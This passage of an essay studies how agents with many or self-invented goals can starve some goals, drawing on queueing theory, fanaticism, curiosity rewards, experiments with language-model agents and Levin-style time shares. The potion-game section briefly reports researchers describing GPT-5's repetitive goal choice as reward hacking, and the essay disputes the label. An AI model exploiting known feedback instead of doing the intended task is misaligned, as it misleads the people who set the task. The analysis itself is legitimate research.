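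$$W_2 = R + aW_1 + bW_2 + aW_2 = \frac{R}{(1-a)(1-a-b)}.$$

In the table, $b$ is 0.05. The hours in brackets are for the case where every goal takes exactly an hour, which makes $R$ half of $a + b$.

| Share of time demanded by urgent goals | Average wait for an urgent goal | Average wait for another goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2R (0.6 hours) | 4.4R (1.2 hours) |
| 0.8 | 5R (2.1 hours) | 33R (14 hours) |
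| 0.9 | 10R (4.8 hours) | 200R (95 hours) |
| 0.94 | 17R (8.3 hours) | 1,667R (825 hours) |
| 0.95 | 20R (10 hours) | no limit |

In the first four rows, the less urgent goals wait but don't starve, because the agent has enough time for everything. A small increase in urgent work can still lengthen their wait from four days to five weeks. An agent that looks only at its urgent goals might not notice the danger, because they wait only 10 hours on average when the average wait for the others becomes infinite.

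No particular goal has to starve even when the goals together demand more time than the agent has. Suppose urgent goals take 96% of the agent's time and the others demand 5%. The others get only the remaining 4%, so their backlog grows by one hour of work every 100 hours. If the agent takes them in order of arrival, one that arrives after 1,000 hours waits about 250 hours, and one that arrives after 10,000 hours waits about 2,500. The agent eventually reaches every goal, but later arrivals wait longer. Goals are permanently neglected once urgent goals alone demand more than 100% of the agent's time. The urgent queue then grows without limit, and the agent eventually stops reaching anything else.

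Changing the order of work can only move the waiting from some goals to others. Virtamo gives a conservation law, due to Leonard Kleinrock, under which

$$aW_1 + bW_2 = \frac{(a+b)R}{1-a-b}$$

however the agent orders its queue. When $a$ is 0.9 and $b$ is 0.05, both sides equal 19R. If the agent ignored urgency and took all goals in order of arrival, each would wait 20R on average. That would cut the wait for less urgent goals from 200R to 20R, and double the wait for urgent ones from 10R to 20R.

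The right order depends on how much each goal loses by waiting. If urgent goals lose most of their value within hours and the others lose nothing, the agent is justified in making the others wait a long time. It goes wrong when it treats urgency as value. An agent that always answers messages worth 1 before starting a project worth 100 an hour may never start the project, even though it values the project more.

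An endless supply of goals causes this kind of starvation, since the urgent goals on a finite list eventually run out. But the rate at which urgent goals arrive matters more than their number. A million urgent goals spread over a long enough time do little harm. An agent that invents goals partly controls this rate. If each hour of urgent work leads to an average of 0.9 hours of further urgent work, a one-hour goal eventually takes ten hours on average. If each hour leads to more than an hour of further work, the work may never end.

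### Enormous stakes and tiny chances

Suppose an agent gains a steady 4 units of value an hour from its ordinary goals. It then thinks of a goal worth a trillion units, with a one-in-a-billion chance of success in each hour of work. The expected gain is 1,000 units an hour, so the agent should drop everything else. If it works for 10,000 hours, it has about one chance in 100,000 of succeeding, so it will almost certainly achieve nothing, when it could have gained 40,000 units from its other goals.

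Philosophers call a decision rule fanatical if it would give up any certain gain for a chance at a large enough prize, however small the chance. Maximising expected value is fanatical if values have no upper limit. Most people find this hard to accept, but *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) argues that the alternatives are worse.

In one argument, it seems reasonable to give up a certain gain for a 99% chance of a vastly larger one, and then to accept another 1% cut in that chance for another vast increase in the gain. After 2,000 such steps, the chance is about two in a billion. Anyone who rejects the final gamble but ranks the options consistently must reject at least one step, which means letting a tiny difference in probability outweigh any difference in value.

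Another argument is against putting a limit on total value. An agent can avoid fanaticism with such a limit, by giving less weight to each further gain, but the weight of a gain then depends on how much value already exists. Whether to take a long shot today could depend on how well people lived in ancient Egypt, which the agent cannot change. Wilkinson's later paper, *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, defends this argument against objections by Jeffrey Russell and Zachary Goodsell.

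Others accept a limit on utility. *Nonstandard numbers for qualitative decision making* calls the economist Robert Aumann's case for bounded utility very convincing. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) describes the drawbacks of both positions. With bounded utility, every gamble has a finite expected value, but the value of an additional happy life must depend on how many others there are. Theorists who keep unbounded utility have found ways to rank gambles with infinite expected values, but no longer assign them numerical values. That is awkward for the value of computation, which is calculated by subtracting the utility lost by computing from the expected benefit, and so needs both as numbers.

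*Evaluating the Infinite* proposes using infinite numbers of different sizes, which would let an agent rank a 2% chance of an infinitely valuable outcome above a 1% chance of the same outcome. Both chances would still rank above every finite goal, so the finite goals would starve.

Some rules leave values unlimited and change how the agent combines them. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) examines when a moral theory that an agent considers improbable can dominate its choices. This can happen if the agent maximises expected value across theories or judges each option by the theory that rates it lowest, but never if it chooses the option with the highest median rating.

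An agent with several estimates of a goal's value could use the median. But if it is 60% confident that the goal is worthless and 40% confident that it is worth 1,000, the median is zero, and the agent would starve a goal that most people would think well worth an hour.

*Exceeding Expectations* (2018) uses stochastic dominance to look for a principled line between ordinary and extreme cases. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value, and a higher chance of reaching some level. On its own, the trillion-point goal doesn't dominate a certain gain of 4, because it gives a much lower chance of reaching 4. An agent that follows only this rule may therefore decline the goal.

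One extravagant goal is enough to starve the others even in a bounded set, but an unbounded set makes the problem worse. Suppose the agent can invent a goal worth $10^n$ for every whole number $n$, and gives it a probability of $1/2^n$. The goal's expected value is $5^n$, which grows without limit as $n$ increases. No goal is best, because the next one always has a higher expected value, so the agent may never start work on any of them.

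Limiting the value of each goal may not work if the set of goals is unbounded. With a limit of a million points, an hour spent on the trillion-point goal gains an expected 0.001 points, which is less than the ordinary goals offer. But if the agent restates that goal as a million goals worth a million points each, all achieved by the same success, they again total a trillion points.

Whether this starvation is justified depends partly on the unresolved dispute over fanaticism. But even an agent that accepts fanaticism needs accurate probabilities. If the true chance of success is one in a trillion an hour, the expected gain from working on the goal is only 1 an hour, and the agent should ignore it. Ten thousand failures in a row would barely help the agent distinguish this chance from the higher one it had assumed. By contrast, when an agent overestimates an ordinary goal by a factor of a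 thousand, a few hours' work usually exposes the error.

### Noise that looks like something to learn

Designers often reward a learning program for curiosity, so that it explores even when success is rare. One common method rewards the program whenever it fails to predict what it will see next. In 2018, Yuri Burda and colleagues tested such agents in a simulated maze with a television in it. The agent could change the channel but couldn't predict what would appear. The television greatly slowed the agents' progress through the maze. Researchers now call this the noisy-TV problem.

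Suppose an agent's prediction error in a new corridor is 8 on the first visit and 4, 2 and 1 on the next three, while its error in front of a television is always 5. An agent that seeks error explores the corridor once, then goes to the television and stays there. An agent that seeks reductions in error gets 4, 2 and 1 from the corridor and nothing from the television, so it stays in the corridor until there is little left to learn.

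The first agent is not making a mistake if it values surprise for its own sake, since the television is an excellent source of it. But designers use prediction error as a sign that the agent has something to learn, and the television produces prediction error even though the agent has nothing to learn from it.

*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) presents a method that rewards an agent for reducing its prediction error. One network predicts the next observation, and a second estimates how large the error would have been before the first network's latest update. The reward is that estimate minus the current error. The paper compares the method with others in Mountain Car, a simple driving problem, and divides the car's possible positions and speeds into 100 regions. In the noisy version, the agent has an extra action that freezes the car and displays random readings.

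| What the agent seeks | Regions visited without noise | Regions visited with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Reductions in prediction error | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement among several predictors | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Prediction error on features the agent can control | 90.9% | 12.8% |

The new method explored more than its rivals when there was noise, but without noise, two of them did much better. In a 3D maze with 2,176 places to visit, it reached an average of 1,434 in one noisy version and 1,340 in the other, more than any rival in either. It also had the best results in four of six tests on Atari games. When Hou and colleagues added noise to Space Invaders, its score fell by 3.9%, while the method that had done best without noise scored zero.

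The last row of the table shows why noise the agent triggers is so hard to filter out. Ignoring everything beyond the agent's control works for a television that is always on, but not for one the agent can control with a remote. *CIG* (2026) uses this kind of noise in its tests, where the agent controls when an image changes but can't predict what will replace it.

A noisy television doesn't always take all of an agent's time. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) describes a four-room maze where the television was a number in one room that changed at random at every step. An agent rewarded for novelty spent two to four times as long in that room as an agent trained to reach a particular goal. Yet the noise lowered the novelty-seeking agent's success rate by only about 11%, compared with 8% for the goal-trained agent.

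Learning progress can also mislead an agent, because the agent has to estimate it from a limited number of attempts. Suppose an agent guesses coin tosses and compares its success rate over ten attempts with the previous ten. It can't improve, but luck alone makes the two rates differ by about 18 percentage points on average. If the agent counts changes in either direction as progress, as MAGELLAN does, guessing coin tosses will often rank above a goal on which it is steadily improving by 10 points. With 1,000 attempts in each group, the average difference falls to about 2 points.

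A single television can trap an agent with only one other thing to do, so the size of the goal set isn't the cause, but a larger set produces more extreme flukes. Among 1,000 goals like guessing coin tosses, two or three will appear to change by at least 70 points in any one comparison. Each fluke disappears when the agent measures that goal again, but by then others have replaced it. Together, the unlearnable goals can take most of the agent's time even though no single goal starves the rest, and an agent that invents goals freely can keep adding to them.

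## Do present AI agents let one self-chosen goal crowd out the rest?

Some agents spend nearly all their time on one goal when they can choose freely, while others spread their time across many. It is harder to tell whether the neglected goals were worth any time, because most experiments so far don't establish how much the goals are worth, and none was designed to detect starvation.

### Six potions and 144 choices

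*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared 175 people with five language models on the same game, which each model played 50 times. The game has six potions, each with a secret recipe of two or four ingredients in a fixed order. In every round the player picks a potion, tries a sequence of ingredients and learns whether it worked. After two compulsory practice attempts at each potion, the player makes 144 free choices, then takes a surprise test on all six recipes.

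The researchers recorded how often players chose the same potion twice in a row. They also calculated the entropy of each player's choices,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of choices that went to potion $i$. Entropy is 0 for a player who always picks the same potion and about 1.79 for one who picks all six equally often. The third column of the table converts the average entropy into the number of equally used potions that would produce it, which is $e^H$.

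| Player | Repeated the last goal | Equivalent number of goals | Success during free choice | Success in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 54% | 5.3 | 40% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53% | 4.5 | 70% | 99% |
| Centaur | 35% | 4.1 | 26% | 17% |
| Qwen3 32B | 94% | 1.2 | 68% | 19% |
| GPT-5 | 93% | 1.1 | 87% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93% | 1.1 | 7% | 16% |

Centaur is a model trained on psychology experiments to imitate human choices. It switched goals more often than people did, but learned little.

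The last three models in the table used barely more than one potion. GPT-5 usually found one recipe and kept making it. Its median test score was 17%, the score a player would get by knowing one recipe in six. Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually stuck with a potion it never managed to make. In all 50 runs, its favourite was the first potion on the list.

Lack of time doesn't explain this. A two-ingredient potion has 12 possible sequences and a four-ingredient potion has 24. There are four potions of the first kind and two of the second, so a player who tried every sequence in turn would know all six recipes within 96 attempts.

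But GPT-5 may not have made a mistake. The instructions explain how to make potions but give no reason to make one rather than another. Finding one recipe and repeating it, while ignoring the other five potions, is the best plan if every filled flask counts equally, but it wastes most of the game if only new recipes count. Molinaro and colleagues describe this behaviour as reward hacking, meaning that the model exploits a known way to get positive feedback, but that description fits only if the player was supposed to learn all the recipes. Claude's choices are harder to defend, since it made few potions and found few recipes.

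GPT-5 used minimal reasoning in these runs, so the researchers also had three of the models reason step by step before each choice. The share of repeated goals fell from 94% to 69% for Qwen and from 53% to 30% for Gemini. For GPT-5 it rose to 98%, and its success rate during free choice rose to 99%. GPT-5 and Qwen were about as repetitive as before when told to act like a university student in a psychology study. The three narrow models also stayed narrow when the researchers replaced the potions with acrobatic moves or nonsense words.

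A newer model, GPT-5.4, played through the same kind of web browser interface as the human players. It repeated its last goal 84% of the time, and its average entropy was equivalent to using 1.3 potions. Unlike GPT-5, it tended to repeat both the potion and the ingredients whether or not they had worked. Its success rate was 27% during free choice and 18% in the test. Using a browser adds other ways to fail, such as misreading the screen, so this result doesn't isolate how the model chooses goals. But it suggests that concentrating on one goal isn't limited to the text version or the older models.

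The game has only six goals, so it can't show what happens as a list grows. An experimenter would have to vary the number of goals to find out whether adding more takes time from the existing ones.

### When persistence loses points

In a second game, the aim is explicit, so it is clear when a player stays with a goal for too long. Over 300 rounds, the player fills nets with crab, octopus or fish and scores a point for each full net. A net holds only one kind of animal, and switching to another kind empties it. The amounts on offer drift and sometimes jump, so abandoning a half-full net can lead to a higher score.

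For each player, Molinaro and colleagues calculated the gain from switching at which the player was equally likely to switch or stay. This gain is 0 for a perfect player. It was 3.2 for people, 2.5 for Gemini, 2.7 for Qwen and 4.6 for GPT-5, so all of them held on too long. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never switched in 30 of its 40 runs and switched only once in each of the others. Centaur's was −1.7, so it switched too early.

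GPT-5's persistence was therefore a mistake, but a fairly small one. The model filled 36.7 nets on average, compared with 38.6 for people and 39.0 for Gemini. Centaur abandoned goals too readily, which did far more harm in this game. It filled only 20.1 nets.

Another experiment shows directly that one goal can draw a model's choices away from another. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026) uses a text-based household where an agent has tasks such as heating a mug and putting it on a side table. The researchers collected 116 situations in which the agent was already at the destination, holding an object it had yet to heat, cool or clean. Putting the object down would immediately satisfy the easier part of the goal, but the agent had to do the other part first.

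One model gave 63.8% of its probability to the easier part of its goal and 14.6% to the part that had to come first. When the researchers removed the easier part and changed nothing else, these figures became 2.5% and 77.6%. All six models shifted in the same direction. The models could identify the right step, but the easier goal drew probability away from it. However, the researchers assigned these goals and measured only the next action, so the effect might not last long enough to crowd out other goals.

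### Thirty hours on an island

*Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026) gave agents far more freedom. Each agent was a coding assistant that controlled a body on a simulated island with raised platforms, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. It had no assigned task, and whenever it stopped, an automatic message told it to continue doing whatever it wanted. Every hour, the system reset the island and cleared the agent's context, but the agent kept its notes.

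Thirteen agents running Claude Opus 4.7 each spent 30 hours on the island. Between them they built towers, climbed, arranged cubes into pictures, made up versions of basketball and bowling, and tested the physics of their world. Eight reached the Spire, the island's highest point, and four built towers at least ten blocks high.

Agents running other recent models did much less. Of five agents running GPT-5.5, only one reported building a tower, and none of the five running Kimi K2.6 reported laying out a pattern on the ground. The GPT-5.5 agents also spent more of their time resting or working on their own files. Each model ran in a different company's coding assistant, so the models may not account for the whole difference.

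Even some Opus agents concentrated heavily on one activity. In each of 25 consecutive sessions, Agent 12 checked a list of its earlier figures and drew a new one on the ground, such as a heart, an anchor, a butterfly or a sailboat. An observer could count this as one goal that took up most of the run or as 25 different goals, so how concentrated the agent looks depends on how finely the observer divides its goals.

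Agent 12 was also the only one of the thirteen that never got onto a raised platform. It measured a tiny rise from jumping, noted as "verified" that jumping was useless for climbing, and told itself not to waste time on it. The other twelve recorded that jumping while moving got them onto higher ground. An agent that stops jumping gets no more evidence about jumping, just as an agent that abandons a good goal after a bad start never learns that it was good. Agent 12 did neglect climbing, but the evidence suggests that its false belief about jumping was the cause, and drawing may simply have filled the time.

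Agent 9 had a more varied start. It reached the Spire in its second hour, spelled its name in cubes in its fourth, and later tried basketball and bowling. From hour 15 to hour 30 it laid out a different pattern every hour, including a sundial, several stars and a series of constellations. One kind of goal could have taken over, or the agent could have run out of other things worth doing with a few objects on a small island. It might also have returned to climbing in a longer run.

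The hourly resets affect both readings. They ruled out any construction that needed more than an hour, so agents could hardly pursue goals with long setup phases. They also kept the agents active. Cloos and colleagues found that without resets, agents often fell into idle loops after a few hours, so some of the variety may be due to the resets.

The researchers then gave the 13 experienced agents new tasks, with an hour for each, and compared them with 13 agents that had never seen the island.

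| Result | 30 hours' experience | No experience |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that built more than two five-block towers | 8 of 13 | 2 of 13 |
| Average number of objects placed on the Spire | 10.3 | 3.5 |
| Agents that failed to throw a block onto the Spire | 3 of 13 | more than half |

When the task was to build the tallest possible tower, the experienced agents and the newcomers did about equally well. But two experienced agents stacked only four blocks, fewer than any of the newcomers. One of the weakest builders had written in its notes that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them and that it should throw them instead. Its towers got taller when the researchers erased this note. Agent 12 still didn't climb onto a platform, even when its task was to put objects on the Spire. Most of the agents had learned useful skills in their free time, but their notes also preserved mistakes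 that prevented them from achieving some goals.

In the main runs, the agents had a file describing them as curious, easily bored and fond of exploring. Cloos and colleagues ran five more Opus agents without this file and with shorter instructions, and saw no clear difference in the range of activities. Five runs might be too few to detect a modest effect, and these agents still received the message telling them to continue. But the GPT-5.5 and Kimi agents had the file and did less, so asking for curiosity is neither necessary nor sufficient for variety.

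### Other reasons for a narrow range

An agent can repeat a goal because it has no record of achieving it. The agent built by Nachkov and colleagues, which runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, sometimes set itself the same task again because it had not recorded finishing it, or had recorded the result but not the task. Its tasks varied most when the researchers encouraged it to store the task, its actions and the outcome together. When they encouraged it to explore its files, it often got stuck reading the same ones.

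This agent also favoured common programming exercises, such as a calculator, a password generator, a palindrome checker and several programs for recognising perfect numbers. Nachkov and colleagues attribute this to the model's training data. When a user asked for something more novel, the agent adjusted its next task, but it didn't save the request and soon lost it. These observations are of a small model, with no counts of how often each behaviour occurred.

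Some larger models choose the same kind of activity each time they are left alone. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, told six models that they had no task and could do what they wanted, and ran each one three times for ten cycles. GPT-5 and o3 took up projects in every run, while Claude Opus 4.1 reflected on its own nature in every run. Grok 4 behaved differently each time. One o3 agent spent all ten cycles on a single project, in which it outlined how ant colonies behave, designed a new search algorithm, and found four bugs in its own code. Staying with one project helped in this case, because an agent that had moved on after two cycles would have had only an outline.

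In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), 20 models could do what they liked for up to ten turns with a computer and web access, and the more capable ones often produced mathematical visualisations. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes an agent that picks its own research topics. In one run, 7 of its 15 candidate topics concerned compression, storage, caching or removing duplicates, which matched the kinds of constraint its instructions had placed on the run. When the instructions welcomed "problems of the AI era", most candidates concerned AI or tools for it.

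This narrowing happens before the agent divides its time. However carefully it allocates computation, it will spend none on a goal it never thinks of. Limiting the time spent on the favourite goal wouldn't fix this, since the agent might spend the rest on similar goals.

Designers can also create the narrowness by accident. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) reports that an agent made rapid early gains, then spent a long time on small variations that almost never helped. It attributes the agent's preference for small changes mainly to its workflow, which accepted or discarded each change according to its immediate result. Under that rule, even a capable agent will neglect ideas that improve results only after several changes. The agent made progress again only after the researchers widened the range of actions it could take.

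Perhaps the clearest case of crowding out in ordinary use is o3 in the AI Village, a project in which agents work on shared goals for days at a time. According to AI Digest's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, o3 regularly abandoned its assigned goals to work on spreadsheets. Agents from late 2025 did substantially better on long, open-ended goals.

Even so, when the organisers let the agents choose their own goals for a week in December 2025, the agents began by documenting supposed computer bugs, most of which were their own errors. AI Digest's *Each agent* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro spent two and a half days trying to receive a single file. Those days went to an obstacle, and a limit on how long to spend on any one obstacle might have been enough to free that time.

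### Variety without investigation

An agent with a wide range of goals may still divide its thought poorly among them. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) argues that present language-model agents explore by producing varied outputs rather than by investigating. It compares two agents studying a new material. One generates many hypotheses, tests them in arbitrary order and adds the failures to its context. The other predicts what each possible experiment would show under each hypothesis, runs the most informative experiment, and uses the result to choose the next.

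On their account, a curious agent predicts how its environment will respond, improves those predictions from what it observes, chooses actions it expects to improve them, and keeps the improvement after its context is gone. An open-ended agent must also decide for itself what to investigate. Choosing actions by expected improvement is close to using the value of computation. But an agent could meet all these conditions and still ignore what the knowledge is worth or what else it could do with the time.

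The potion game gives some support to the distinction. Language models pick their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. When Molinaro and colleagues set it to zero, Centaur repeated its last goal 99% of the time, up from 35%, so its variety had come almost entirely from random sampling. Gemini still used the equivalent of 3.7 potions, so most of its variety had another source, such as its record of earlier attempts.

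One objection to Amayuelas and colleagues is that a model's predictions can improve as its context fills with observations, even though its weights stay fixed. They accept that this may count as learning from interaction, but reply that it doesn't make the agent choose actions in order to learn, and that the improvement is lost when the context is gone.

In at least one episode on the island, Agent 9 seems to have gone further and investigated how throwing works. It noticed that a block thrown in mid-jump went unusually high, and proposed that the block inherits the thrower's velocity. It then tested whether a throw made while falling would peak lower, found that it did, and recorded the result in notes that survived the hourly reset. One episode doesn't establish that the agent usually chooses its actions this way. Amayuelas and colleagues suggest testing whether an agent prefers the more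 informative of two actions that are about equally useful for its task.

Other agents fail to use what they find. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which agents could run a command that returned the complete solution to their task. The agents saw the command's documentation in over 90% of attempts but used the command in fewer than 7%. Some may have avoided it because it looked like cheating. The gap was smaller on another benchmark, where agents discovered solutions in about 80% of runs and used them in 37% to 50% of cases.

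None of the agents in these experiments is known to calculate the value of computation, so their narrowness isn't evidence that the rule itself leads to starvation. But models can budget sensibly in some settings. *AllocBench* (2026) tests whether a model with a limited budget waits to see if a kind of case recurs before committing resources to it. Four leading models committed at first sight 4% to 28% of the time when the problem was abstract, and 88% to 100% of the time when the same problem was presented as a decision about using tools. An agent that committed this early to goals that kept arriving would use up its budget on the first ones before it knew what the later ones were worth.

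## Can an agent guarantee every goal some thought?

An agent with an endless list of goals can't protect them all from starvation by giving each a fixed minimum share of its time. Suppose every goal gets at least a share $s > 0$. For any whole number $N$ greater than $1/s$, the first $N$ goals need at least $Ns$ of the agent's time, which is more than all of it. If the minimum is 1%, the agent has no room for a 101st goal. A faster computer gets more done in each share, but the shares still can't add up to more than 100%.

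The proof doesn't rule out other guarantees. The agent can give every goal a positive share if the shares get smaller further down the list. It can also let each goal's share shrink over time while the total thought the goal receives keeps growing.

### Shares that shrink down the list

Number the goals 1, 2, 3 and so on, and give goal $k$ a share of $1/(k(k+1))$. This equals $1/k - 1/(k+1)$, so when we add up the shares, everything cancels except the two ends:

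$$\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{1}{k(k+1)} = 1 - \frac{1}{n+1}.$$

The shares never add up to more than 1, however long the list gets. The agent could also use shares of $1/2^k$, which fall much faster. *Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (Orseau, Hutter and Lelis, 2024) shows that, in general, a job that needs $\tau$ steps and has a fixed share $w$ finishes within $(\tau+1)/w$ steps. A small share therefore slows a goal by a factor of about $1/w$.

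| Goal | Slowdown with shares of $1/(k(k+1))$ | Slowdown with shares of $1/2^k$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 12 | 8 |
| 10 | 110 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 420 | about 1 million |
| 100 | 10,100 | about $10^{30}$ |

The agent can't avoid the slowdown by choosing different shares. If no goal gets a larger share than the one before it, goal 10 gets at most a tenth of the time, because each of the nine goals before it gets at least as much.

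An agent that uses fixed shares can divide its time with hardly any computation and without a list of future goals, a common scale or stable values, so it needs none of the four assumptions. But someone has to number the goals, and their order now determines their priority, as their values did before. Moving a goal from tenth place to first speeds it up 55 times. Numbering the goals as they arrive avoids having to judge their importance, but it gives the oldest goal half the agent's time until that goal is finished, however trivial it is.

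If every goal takes an hour, the agent does better to finish them in order. The tenth is then done after 10 hours, while a share of 1/110 guarantees only completion within about 110 hours. Shares are useful when a goal might be impossible, since an agent that must finish each goal before starting the next would never reach the goals after it.

### Levin search

In 1973, Leonid Levin used shares of this kind to search for a program that solves a given problem. The problem's answers must be quick to check, as they are when factoring a number. As Hutter (2002) explains in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, Levin search runs every possible program at once, gives a program that is $l$ bits long a share of $2^{-l}$, checks each program's output, and stops at the first correct answer. The shares add up to at most 1 as long as no program is the beginning of another.

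If some program $p$ of length $l$ solves the problem, the search takes at most

$$2^{l} \times (\text{running time of } p + \text{time to check its answer}).$$

The searcher doesn't need to know which program works, or which of the others would run forever. Hutter also describes a simpler version by Li and Vitányi, which runs the first program at every second step, the second program at every second remaining step, and so on. The order begins 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1, 4, and program $k$ gets $1/2^k$ of the steps.

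Theorists call $2^l$ a constant because it doesn't grow with the size of the problem, but it can be very large. Even if a 50-bit program, about as long as six characters of text, would solve the problem in one second, Levin search could take 36 million years. Hutter (2007) notes in *Algorithmic Information Theory* that running two methods side by side takes at most twice as long as running the faster one alone, but he concludes that with infinitely many methods, the constants make universal search inapplicable in its basic form. He credits Jürgen Schmidhuber with the first practical variants, which choose the programming language carefully, adapt the shares of time and reuse solutions to earlier problems.

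Hutter's own algorithm removes the multiplying factor. It spends 10% of its time searching through all possible proofs for programs that provably solve the problem within a provable time limit. Another 10% goes to calculating those limits for the problem at hand, and the remaining 80% to running whichever program currently has the lowest limit. If $t_p(x)$ is the proven limit for program $p$ on problem $x$, the total time is at most

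$$5\,t_p(x) + d_p \cdot (\text{time to calculate } t_p(x)) + c_p.$$

The constants $d_p$ and $c_p$ don't depend on $x$, so on large enough problems the algorithm is only about five times slower than $p$, provided the limit is quick to calculate. But $c_p$ covers the search for the proof, and it doubles with each extra bit of the proof's length. A proof of 1,000 bits, about the length of a sentence, contributes a factor of about $10^{301}$. *The New AI* notes that multiplicative and additive constants can both make universal search infeasible in practice.

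*The program is still there* (Silva, 2026) suggests that better engineering alone won't remove such factors. It studies searches that learn about a candidate program only from its score, which is how much of a target sequence it reproduces. In one example, a program contains hidden binary digits, and every wrong guess scores zero. With 20 digits, a search by score needs about 524,000 guesses on average, while a method that reads the program's first output can work out each digit with a few arithmetic operations. Silva also proves that, under certain conditions, each bit of knowledge built into a search can at most halve the number of candidates left to score. His own system uses such knowledge and found programs for 2,383 of 3,914 sequences. However, he proves that the part that infers a program's structure avoids the exponential search only by leaving some programs out of reach.

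Levin search also has an easier task than an agent with many goals. All its programs are candidate solutions to the same problem, so once one succeeds, the search can abandon the rest without losing anything. An agent with compatible goals incurs a separate loss for each goal it delays.

The agent can limit the damage by using shares for only part of its time. Suppose it allocates 95% of its time by the value of computation and reserves the other 5% for shares, with goal $k$ getting $1/(k(k+1))$ of the reserve. Goal 10 is then slowed by a factor of at most 2,200. If all its goals have diminishing returns, the agent still achieves at least 95% of the value it could have had. It can lose more if some goals have setup phases, as the newspaper company would if it gave up its sixth hour. Someone must also choose the size of the reserve.

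### Equal shares of a growing list

An agent that doesn't want to rank its goals could divide its time equally among those it has so far. If it has $n(t)$ goals at step $t$, each gets $1/n(t)$ of that step. By step $T$, the first goal has received

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{1}{n(t)}.$$

Its total grows without limit only if this sum does, which depends on how fast the list grows.

| Number of goals at step $t$ | First goal's total after a million steps | Total if the agent runs forever |
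|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | unlimited |
| $\sqrt{t}$ | about 2,000 | unlimited |
| $t$ | about 14.4 | unlimited |
| $t^2$ | less than 1.65 | less than 1.65 |

When $n(t) = t$, every goal eventually gets as much thought as it needs, but a goal that arrives at step 1,000 doesn't get its tenth unit of thought until about step 22 million. When $n(t) = t^2$, a goal that arrives at step 100 never gets more than about a hundredth of a unit. No goal ever gets two units in this case, so if goals need that much setup before they gain anything, none of them ever gains.

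These figures assume that goals stay on the list. If the agent finishes goals as fast as they arrive, $n(t)$ stops growing, as in a queue that isn't overloaded, and the problem disappears.

Equal division drops the same assumptions as fixed shares and needs no ranking, but the agent has to decide what counts as one goal. As with the Nash bargaining product, splitting a goal in two increases its share. An agent that invents goals also controls the number of goals, $n(t)$, so each goal it adds takes time from all the others.

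Orseau and colleagues met the same difficulty in a search for a single solution. In one of their examples, the solution is one of $2^{100}$ endpoints of a branching tree. The tree has 1,000 marked points halfway along, and one of them leads to the solution. A program that finds the marked points and then searches beyond each of them needs about $10^{18}$ steps, while a search that ignores them could need $10^{30}$. Dividing effort among the marked points therefore works extremely well, as long as there aren't too many. If they keep appearing endlessly, an equal division may never reach the solution.

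Their remedy is to give the $k$th marked point a weight of $1/k$ and divide the effort in proportion to the weights. The total of these weights grows without limit, but slowly. With a million goals on the list, it is about 14.4, so goal 10 still gets 1/144 of the agent's time. Goal 1,000 gets about 1/14,400, compared with less than one millionth under fixed shares of $1/(k(k+1))$. Even when the list grows as $t^2$, the first goal receives about 38,000 of the first million steps. Early goals get these larger shares at the expense of the newest, so the agent again depends on having thought of its best goals early.

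### Waiting and exploring

Many computer schedulers raise a job's priority the longer it waits, which engineers call ageing. Suppose an agent always works on the goal with the highest priority, and a goal's priority is its value plus 0.1 for each hour it has waited. A one-hour goal worth 50 arrives every hour. Without ageing, a goal worth 4 would never get a turn, but with ageing it outranks each new arrival after 460 hours. If no goal is worth more than 50, only goals that arrive within those 460 hours can overtake it, so the agent always works on it eventually.

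This guarantee holds for an endless supply of goals, and the agent doesn't need to forecast them. It still has to value all goals on one scale, and the ageing rate sets how much value an hour of waiting adds to a goal. If a goal worth 4 also arrives every hour, the agent eventually spends half its time on each kind, and its average gain falls from 50 an hour to 27. The guarantee fails if values have no limit. If each hour's new goal is worth 0.2 more than the one before, an old goal that gains 0.1 an hour never catches up.

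Search programs can starve options in the same way. *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees* (2018) describes a program that always examines the most probable option next. If one branch is an endless chain of options that each have probability 1/2, the program follows it forever and never examines an option with probability 1/4. The paper's remedy, adapted from Levin search, is to examine the option with the lowest ratio of depth to probability first. An option at depth 2 with probability 1/4 scores 8. The chain's options score 2, 4, 6, 8 and then 10, so the program examines the 1/4 option before the chain's fifth. *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving* (2026) uses this rule to decide which line of a language model's reasoning to extend.

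A minimum exploration rate makes the agent occasionally retry goals it has given up on. The agent that abandons one good goal in nine after a bad start could try each abandoned goal again once every 100 hours. It would then need two more attempts on average to restore its confidence in a good one. If the goal is poor, each attempt loses a quarter of a success, which is a small loss for the chance to correct a mistake that would otherwise be permanent. The agent also no longer has to assume that a goal's prospects stay the same, because it will eventually notice if they improve.

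But an agent with a hundred abandoned goals would spend every hour retrying them, which is the same limit that applies to equal shares. MAGELLAN made one in five of its goal choices at random. With 25,000 goals, this guarantees each goal about one attempt in 125,000, or about four over the 500,000 episodes of training. Four attempts would reveal an easy goal, but not one the agent achieves one time in a hundred. How often to retry an abandoned goal depends on how much it might be worth, so setting the rate also requires a value judgement.

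### Fair turns

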